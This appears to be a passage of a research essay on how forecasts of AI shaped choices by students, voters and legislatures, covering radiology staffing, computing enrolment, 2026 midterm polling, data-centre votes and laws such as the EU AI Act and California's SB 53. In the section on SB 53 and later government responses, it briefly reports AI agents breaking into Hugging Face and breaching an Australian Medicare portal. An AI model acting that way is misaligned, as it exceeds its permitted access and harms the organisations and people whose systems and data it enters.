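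Radiologists are also leaving faster. The American College of Radiology reports that the share who quit the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and had already reached 2.0% before the pandemic. In a workforce of 38,000, that is about 530 more departures a year, more than the 359 yearly training places added since 2010. The College points to burnout, falling payments and larger practices taking over small ones, though fear of AI could also have hastened some retirements.

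Doctors are ordering more scans as the population ages. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that AI contributed by making imaging cheaper and faster. The College expects the workforce to grow by about 21% by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the recent rate, while demand grows by 17% to 25% depending on the type of scan, so the shortage would stay about as bad as it is now.

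Hinton's forecast probably did little to cause the shortage of radiologists, mainly because the people who run training programmes ignored it. If they had admitted nobody for five years, at roughly 1,200 places a year, the country would have about 6,000 fewer radiologists, or 15% of the workforce. That would have done far more damage than the forecast did by influencing students' career choices.

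### What AI can do in radiology now

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, even though it uses AI in radiology, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One tool there saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Other software drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports and saves them nearly an hour per shift.

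Gans cites an analysis by Deena Mousa that helps explain why. Most radiology models detect one condition in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Interpreting images also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, with the rest spent supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

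That analysis dates from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since, but better software would not remove the legal and financial obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm thousands of patients.

Gans thinks the survival of radiologists should make people more confident about other jobs, since radiology looked especially vulnerable. That inference is weaker for jobs without the licensing and insurance rules that help protect radiologists. Programmers don't need a licence, and no public insurer requires a human to check software, so they have much less protection if AI learns to do their work.

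### The fall in computing enrolment

American students have begun to avoid computing. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that the number of students in four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell by 11% in one year. The table shows the latest year-on-year changes in enrollment in the wider category of computer and information sciences, alongside health subjects. The spring figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), and the preliminary autumn figures come from its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

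| Field and type of institution | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, four-year | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Health, four-year | at least +6.0% | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year | at least +6.0% | +4.3% |

Some of these students may have stayed close to computing. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* of university computing departments reports that the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9%. But the number of new bachelor's students across all computing subjects was roughly level, according to the association. Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science did not shrink in 2025, and also the only one to have launched a major in AI.

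Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* describes an October 2025 survey of 3,801 students for the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education. In the survey, 16% of students said they had changed their field because of AI's potential impact (21% of men and 12% of women).

Gallup recruited these students from an online panel of people who had volunteered to take surveys. These volunteers may spend more time online and think about AI more than other students, and a large sample does not correct for that. Gallup also did not ask whether students had moved towards or away from fields exposed to AI. If 16 students out of 100 switch because of AI, nine away from exposed fields and seven towards them, those fields have a net loss of only two students.

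### Fear of AI or a weak job market?

Computing enrolment also fell in the early 2000s, after the dot-com crash and before chatbots were a common concern. A shortage of jobs can therefore reduce enrolment even when students aren't worried about AI. Technology companies have cut jobs in recent years, and students may be responding to those cuts rather than to predictions about AI.

The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* scores each degree by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually take. Between 2024 and 2025, enrolment fell 8% in computing but rose in engineering and business, which are also highly exposed. Enrolment in the most exposed degrees as a group was 8% higher than in 2017. If students were avoiding degrees because of AI, enrolment should have fallen in all the highly exposed ones.

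That is good evidence that students are not generally avoiding fields exposed to AI, though the comparison with 2017 includes five years of growth before ChatGPT. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, degrees more exposed to AI tended to do worse, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The argument also depends on how one measures exposure. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, scored fields by the tasks, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", in their course descriptions at 1,019 American colleges. By this measure, engineering and business are among the less exposed fields, so their growth fits the idea that students are avoiding AI. Light found that between 2022–23 and 2025–26, a field lost about 1.5% of its enrolment relative to a field one standard deviation less exposed. The effect is small but growing, and part of it comes from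 subjects such as English, which had been losing students long before ChatGPT.

Computing has fallen much more than 1.5%, so something besides its general exposure to AI must be involved. Students may worry about coding in particular, which AI does unusually well, or they may have seen recent graduates struggle to find work. These explanations are hard to separate because AI may be contributing to the weak job market. Some employers have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, and employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to it. A student who avoids computing because her brother can't find a programming job may be responding to AI's effects without having thought about AI.

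Graduate enrolment is even harder to interpret. The Computing Research Association reports that the total number of computer science master's students fell by about 26% in 2025, and lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes. More than half of new students on these courses come from abroad.

Evidence about graduates is less gloomy than the enrolment figures. The Economic Innovation Group found that the share of young computer science graduates working in computing jobs fell by less than one percentage point between the years before the pandemic and 2023–24. It also cites *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks earned higher salaries and found work faster after ChatGPT's release. But the occupation figures leave out graduates still looking for a job and stop before the most capable coding systems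 arrived.

### Why a wrong choice is costly

Students can lose a lot by misjudging a field's prospects. Damia Sargent chose computer science at a small college in Utah when the subject was booming. MarketWatch reports that she graduated in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while looking for a web developer job. Her story alone does not show that AI was responsible for her difficulty finding work. The medical students who gave up on radiology after 2016 made the opposite mistake by avoiding a field with plenty of jobs and very high pay.

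A risky field is much more attractive to a student who can change course later. Suppose a student is choosing between computing and nursing. Computing would leave her $300,000 better off over her career if demand for programmers holds up, and $200,000 worse off if AI reduces it. She should choose computing if she thinks the chance of reduced demand is below 60%, since 0.4 × 300 = 0.6 × 200. Now suppose she will know the answer after two years and can then switch to nursing at a total cost of $50,000. Computing is now the better choice if she thinks that chance is below about 86%.

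A future radiologist will find it hard to change course. Someone who starts medical school in 2026 will finish training in about 2036. In 2023 Hinton revised his forecast, saying AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. A student today therefore faces much the same question as one did in 2016, and Hinton's second forecast is not necessarily wrong because his first one was.

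Students can also make each other's choices worse. Suppose that employers hire 100 new programmers a year and 130 graduate. Only 80 people then enrol, and four years later there are too few graduates. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. The American figures may show the start of one, since universities awarded a record number of computer science degrees in 2025 while new enrolments fell. The chief executive of Sargent's old college expects an eventual shortage, though he has a financial interest in enrolment. If AI meanwhile reduces yearly hiring from 100 to 60, however, 80 graduates will still be too many.

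*Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026) models how risk-averse people choose between kinds of training. In the model, they avoid the paths where AI's effects are hardest to predict, which reduces employment in the most uncertain path by up to 7%. A field can therefore lose students even if the average forecast for it is good, and louder disagreement among experts might do as much harm as pessimism.

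*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages five measures of exposure to AI and suggests that students who value safety look for less exposed jobs in well-paid fields. Those who enjoy change can still reasonably choose business, technology or analysis. This advice is sensible, but an average hides disagreements between rankings, such as when engineering is near the top of one and well down another. Students can also hedge by combining subjects. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment is plunging*, describes a programme at Colby College in Maine that taught AI to students from 23 majors without requiring programming experience.

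### Experiments on what students believe

Enrolment figures cannot show what students would have chosen if they had heard something different about AI. *ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (Huseynov, 2023) tested how such information affects earnings expectations in an experiment with 716 American students. Each student estimated the chance of earning more than $59,600, the median starting salary for graduates, then read either hopeful or gloomy extracts from an article about ChatGPT and answered again. On average, estimates fell by about 10% of their original value after the gloomy extracts and by about 4% after the hopeful ones. Students' expected salaries did not change.

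Huseynov's study had no comparison group that read about something other than AI. Students might therefore have become less confident because of any mention of AI, or lowered their estimates because they were asked twice. A planned experiment, *AI and Labour Market Expectations*, includes a group that reads unrelated material, which would resolve this uncertainty. Huseynov also measured only beliefs, and students who feel less confident may still choose the same degree.

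Chuan et al. (2026) registered a field experiment, *Adapting to AI*, in April 2026 to track what students actually do. They aim to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large American state university. Half will explore an interactive chart that ranks occupations by their exposure to AI and ask a chatbot about it. The other half will see the same occupations listed alphabetically and talk to a chatbot that gives ordinary careers advice. The researchers will then link both groups to university records of their courses, majors and graduation, and later to job data. The study runs until 2036, and the registry entry lists no results.

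The researchers expect to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations. If 16% of the comparison group changed major, an effect of that size would raise the share to between 18% and 19% among students who saw the AI information. With 1,500 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect an effect that small only about half the time, although adjusting for students' earlier answers could improve the odds. A null result would therefore rule out a mass change of plans, but a modest change could still have gone undetected.

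A Danish experiment could produce results sooner. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, planned to invite more than 100,000 people who had recently left school or were about to. Some participants read that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities, and others read that it may worsen them. Separately, half learn how much of the work AI can already do in two fields they are considering, such as gardening and economics. This design can distinguish students who misjudge what AI can do from those who judge it correctly but expect the wrong effect on jobs. The trial runs until the end of December 2026 and has no published results. The researchers hope to check participants' answers against their applications and enrolments.

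## What voters wanted and what legislatures did

Voters who want AI regulated depend on legislators to act, whereas a student who thinks AI will take over programming can switch to nursing without waiting for anyone. Legislators respond to how much an issue matters to voters as well as to what voters think about it. When the US held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, large majorities wanted stricter rules for AI, but hardly anyone named it as the issue that decided their vote.

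### Support for rules

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulating advanced AI, asked likely voters in June 2026 whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary. They preferred required review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Given a choice between only the ban and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

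The group wrote its own questions, and the option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, goals few people would oppose. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. But Quinnipiac University, which had no stake in the result, found something similar in a late September poll, where 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

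People in other countries have similar priorities. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country except China.

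Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that the American approach to AI fits public preferences less well than the EU's or China's, even among Americans. They also found that highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals favoured safety less strongly than other people did. Many legislators come from this group, so they may underestimate how much their voters want caution. Congress has had public support for regulating AI for some time, so a lack of support does not explain its failure to pass a comprehensive law.

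### How much AI mattered to the vote

Polls on AI's importance in the midterms produced figures from 1% to 56%. In May, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reported that 1% of likely voters in competitive districts wanted Congress to make AI its top priority. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest of any option (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026).

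| Poll in 2026 | What it asked | AI or data centres | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, May | Top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in your vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction "extremely important" to your vote | 30% | Iran, 47% |
| NBC, election day | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor | 56% | |
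| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% | |

The results differ mostly because of how the polls asked the question. Navigator made people choose one issue, while AP-NORC let them name as many as they liked. In the AP-NORC poll, the percentages for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of these five issues. Someone who cares about AI but cares more about grocery prices would count towards AP-NORC's 35% but not Navigator's 1%.

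AI also ranked low when voters could answer in their own words or name a single top issue. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% named something economic and fewer than 4% named AI. In Pew's October survey, 84% considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In the *AP Voter Poll* (2026) on election day, about four in ten voters said the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

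An issue can also matter to voters without helping either party. If both candidates promise to restrict data centres, a voter who cares only about that issue has no reason to prefer either one. In September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led.

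Democrats went on to win both the House and the Senate, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. AI is unlikely to have caused this, since voters had no clear preference between the parties on the issue.

*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The survey did not ask how fast staff thought AI was advancing, but even those who expected transformative AI within five years would have had little electoral reason to spend a legislator's time on it.

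### Are data centres about AI?

AI had its clearest effect in local votes on data centres. Voters sided with opponents of development in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and defeating 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these places.

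These places had already put the issue on the ballot, so they may not be typical, but opposition was also widespread nationally. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). That doesn't mean the issue won them the elections, since Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached, and Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

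Many of the objections to data centres would apply to any large industrial building. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes anger about utility costs and fears for jobs in Pennsylvania. One candidate there compared data-centre companies with earlier businesses that had taken what they wanted and left residents to clean up.

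Other objections concerned the technology or its owners. People in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some feared more surveillance. When told that data centres supported services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those already worked well enough. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry more about a world that was changing too fast and slipping out of their control than about anything in particular AI had done.

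In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of respondents preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included rules on safety, security and transparency, along with job protections such as retraining. Rules about AI models don't reduce a data centre's water use or its neighbours' electricity bills, so they should have made no difference to people who objected only to the building. Some of the 19-point fall may reflect a preference for whichever option sounds like a compromise, but the result still suggests that part of the opposition is about how companies develop and use AI.

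That still does not show what people think about AI progress. One voter might oppose a data centre because she expects it to help AI replace her at work. Her neighbour might oppose it because he thinks AI is a bubble and expects to pay for power lines to an empty building. They would vote the same way, so the result is not evidence that voters underestimate or overestimate AI.

### What local officials expected

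The best evidence on officials' beliefs is rather old. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed 524 elected local US officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

Over the same period, officials became more pessimistic. The share who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Across both surveys, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community between 2025 and 2050, and 17% expected it to increase them.

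In 2022, 57% of local officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and only 30% thought it likely. By November 2026, voters in ten states were deciding what their local governments should do about data centres. The officials' forecast was not necessarily wrong for most of them, because most places held no such vote and an official asked about "AI-related decisions" in 2022 may have been thinking of buying software. But most also felt unprepared, with 52% saying they were too poorly informed to make such decisions and 30% saying they were adequately informed.

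Democratic and Republican officials in the survey had similar expectations for most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to address them. This suggests that officials' policy preferences depended on more than the effects they expected from AI. Overall, 76% of officials supported retraining, while 58% opposed a universal basic income.

### Laws accused of coming too early

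Critics often cite the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI law as examples of premature regulation. Both governments postponed important parts of their laws before those parts took effect.

| Law | Approved | Main dates and changes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Rules for high-risk uses due in August 2026, then postponed | High-risk rules due in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
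| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Due in February 2026, postponed to June 2026, then replaced | Narrower law due in January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never became law |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Took effect in January 2026 | In force |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI by its purpose, so a system that ranked job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. This approach does not suit a general-purpose model, which can both rank applicants and write poetry. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added separate duties for the makers of such models, with stricter duties for those who make the most powerful models.

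The people who drafted the EU AI Act acted early but still failed to anticipate how AI would develop. Their problem was closer to underestimation than to the exaggerated forecasts that critics of premature law usually blame. The duties for general-purpose models, which were added late, began to apply on schedule in August 2025, while the EU postponed the older rules on high-risk uses.

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems largely for administrative reasons. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards when testing and documenting these systems, but the standards bodies had not finished writing the standards. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. European companies and the US government had pressed for lighter regulation, and the Commission presented the delay as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive.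 None of these reasons depended on AI having advanced more slowly than expected.

Colorado's law was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that companies were already using in 2024 to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It was not a response to forecasts of rapid progress, either. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the organisations would also have had to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

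Businesses, hospitals and schools complained about the cost of complying with the law, and AI developers and their customers each wanted the other to bear more of the liability. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law by five months in a special session. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that relies mainly on telling people when AI has influenced a decision and letting them correct errors or ask for a human review.

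The delays limited the damage from getting the law wrong, because most of its duties never applied. But companies had spent money preparing for them, and Coloradans went more than two years without the promised protection. A longer consultation period might have helped, but an expiry date would not have, because the difficulties appeared before the law took effect.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California considered two very different bills on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster.

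Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings. He agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His stated reasons therefore did not include a belief that AI was progressing slowly. Large technology companies and investors had also lobbied hard against the bill, and their influence on the veto is hard to separate from that of his stated reasons.

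Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report certain incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a way to shut down a model, and it creates no new liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed the bill. SB 53 costs developers much less than SB 1047 would have, and it gives the state information it could use to write a stricter law later.

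Legislators had foreseen that companies might lose control of their models, but SB 53, the narrower law that came out of this compromise, was a poor fit for the incidents of 2026. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without physically hurting anyone, so that part of the definition would not have covered the attack, though another part covers some models that deceive their developers. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model's unprompted behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not it had injured anyone.

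### Governments after the incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal containing Medicare data. The government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and Australia was planning tougher rules.

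In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It shelved them in December 2025, choosing to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The breach came six months later. The guardrails might not have prevented it, because it is unclear whether they would have applied to an agent run by OpenAI, an American company. A duty to report incidents promptly would have been more useful, if the company had complied.

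American authorities used existing laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case has not been decided. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, had begun investigating in the summer. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

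Governments can respond this way without having forecast anything, because a general duty not to endanger or deceive people also covers new technology. They responded within months, while the EU needed more than three years to pass the AI Act. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and depends on someone discovering it. Mills reports that Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk, because no court could remedy the harm afterwards.

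### What displaced workers have received

Legislatures have done much less about job losses. In May 2026 the political economist Andy Hall reviewed three years of state AI bills for *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Most of the bills on work limited how employers could use AI to monitor staff or make decisions such as hiring and firing. Republican bills tended to focus on collecting data and planning for the future workforce. Hall found no state or federal bill that addressed the mass displacement of workers that AI executives were predicting.

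The main new measures since then are disclosure rules like California's, which may show where help is needed but give laid-off workers no money or training. AI companies have proposed more than legislatures have passed. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has suggested "Automation Adjustment Assistance", modelled on a federal programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade. Congress let that programme lapse in 2022.

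Legislation is lacking partly because few politicians know what to propose. When a moderator at a Newsweek event asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, Mamo said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." He mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but acknowledged that it would be hard to tell when automation had caused a layoff.

Legislators may also have looked at the evidence and decided to wait. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment to stay around 5%, and to be only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. A legislator who believed this could reasonably wait before extending unemployment benefits. But the economists disagreed widely about the effects of rapid progress.

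### Did misjudged progress cause these outcomes?

If Congress failed to act because its members underestimated AI, members who expected faster progress should have supported stronger laws. No survey has tested this on members of Congress. Among local officials, the two parties differed more over policy than over what they expected AI to do. The White House knew that AI was advancing quickly and reached the opposite conclusion to many campaigners. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* notes that the framework it released in March 2026 concentrated on overriding state AI laws, along with some measures to protect children. President Trump wanted to expand AI as fast as possible, which is a disagreement about policy and does not imply that he underestimated the technology.

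Party conflict only partly explains the gap between what voters wanted and what legislatures did, because voters in both parties support safety standards and both Republicans and Democrats have sponsored AI bills. The conflict is partly between the president and members of his own party, and partly over whether states may pass their own laws. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

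Lobbying probably mattered, though its effect on elections is easy to exaggerate. Gage counts $72.3 million spent on the midterms by super PACs focused on AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want more safeguards spent $44.4 million. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

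Many Republicans lost that night for other reasons, so the results are weak evidence of how well the money worked. Spending can also influence legislators before an election. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025. A member of Congress might have avoided sponsoring a strict bill for fear of becoming its target, even if the network spent nothing in her district. Companies also influence laws in ways that campaign accounts do not record, such as helping to draft amendments.

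Administrative weakness best explains the EU's delay, since unfinished standards would have made the high-risk rules hard to follow whatever companies or politicians wanted. Colorado's delay came mainly from a dispute over who should pay. Misjudging AI progress explains some of the flaws in these laws better than it explains their timing. For example, the Commission's first draft lacked rules for general-purpose models, and California's definition of an incident left out most of what happened in 2026.

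For displaced workers, low salience and real uncertainty about jobs seem the most likely causes. Better forecasts might reduce the uncertainty, but it is unclear whether they would affect salience, because survey experiments on AI forecasts have hardly tested it.

### A sudden backlash

AI may not remain a low priority for voters. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He thinks disruption will arrive sooner than most people expect. He also thinks that the longer Congress postpones serious policy, the more likely it is to end up with "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis", which might fail to protect Americans and still badly damage US competitiveness.

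McGuire partly bases his prediction on a forecast that the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election, after about eight doublings at four months each. The forecast has the same weakness as O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-fold increase. His warning about hasty law depends only on an event serious enough to make voters demand action before Congress has a good bill ready, not on the 250-fold figure.

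Hall thinks a populist backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. In earlier elections, the president's party lost about one point of the vote when unemployment rose by one point, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and that the historical pattern comes from recessions, whereas AI might raise unemployment while the economy grows. The economists' forecast for rapid AI progress would not quite meet his threshold, because it puts unemployment only about one point above their usual forecast.

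Hall also expects the effects to spread beyond people who lose their jobs. Voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and to people like them. If AI put 3% of workers out of a job and each had ten friends or relatives who voted, a large part of the electorate would know someone affected. Legislators would then turn to whatever policies were already under discussion, which he fears would include data-centre moratoria, bans on AI in whole sectors and taxes on computing power regardless of its use.

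Six months after he wrote this, voters approved 27 local measures against data centres, although unemployment had not risen as he described. Whether these measures were badly aimed depends on their purpose. A town can protect its water supply by keeping a data centre out. But this does little to prepare the town for AI, because the company can build elsewhere and local employers can still use its models.

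Larger moratoria could have a greater effect. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. Such moratoria might slow AI down and give governments time to prepare, but the time would help only if governments used it. The moratoria would also delay AI's benefits, and they would not make the models that companies already have any safer.

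Frazier blames bad law on exaggerated forecasts and McGuire blames delay, but both could be right about the same law. A legislature that underestimates AI for years has no careful bill to pass when an incident frightens voters, and it may then overestimate how soon the next incident will come. So far the 2026 incidents have led mainly to lawsuits, investigations and plans, a more measured response than either feared.

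Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. It would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the current Congress, and would be the strongest American AI law so far. He thinks the Democrats' large majorities, the defeat of candidates backed by the industry and companies' fear of a hostile Congress make this more likely, though Trump would have to sign it. His forecast depends on legislators, since the election was fought mainly over the economy and he does not think AI decided most people's votes.

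No comparable bill for workers is waiting to be passed. Hall wants researchers to draft and test policies for them now, and wants AI companies to commit to sharing profits if unemployment reaches an agreed level. Such a trigger would work only if someone could measure how much of the unemployment was due to AI, which the unticked boxes on New York's layoff notices suggest will be difficult.

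## Early and late preparation for other dangers

It is too early to say whether legislatures are preparing for AI too slowly or too hastily. With older dangers, people know the outcome and can compare the effects of early and late preparation. But researchers have studied only a handful of cases closely, and they chose those cases with hindsight. A late response to a disaster leads to a public inquiry, and people remember an expensive false alarm as a warning, but a danger that a government handled cheaply and in time is easy to forget.

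Outcomes alone also do not show whether a decision was sensible, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the danger never arrives. Past cases are useful for learning how officials and voters behave under uncertainty and which preparations are hard to improvise, but not for estimating how likely rapid AI progress is.

### The first Covid lockdown

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to keep their distance from one another, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The order came a week too late, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025. The Inquiry estimated that ordering people to stay at home a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. It also found that if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or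 unnecessary.

Officials had underestimated how far the virus had already spread, as well as how fast it would grow. Tests were scarce, so ministers did not know how many people were infected, and the health department gave them misleading assurances. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times the earlier estimate. Governments could similarly underestimate current AI capabilities if companies do not tell them what their unreleased models can do.

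The 23,000 figure comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a simulation of the epidemic to data on deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then reran it with a different lockdown date.

| Timing | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
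| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Because infections were multiplying, locking down a week later would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, far more than the 23,000 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented. Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June, and that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

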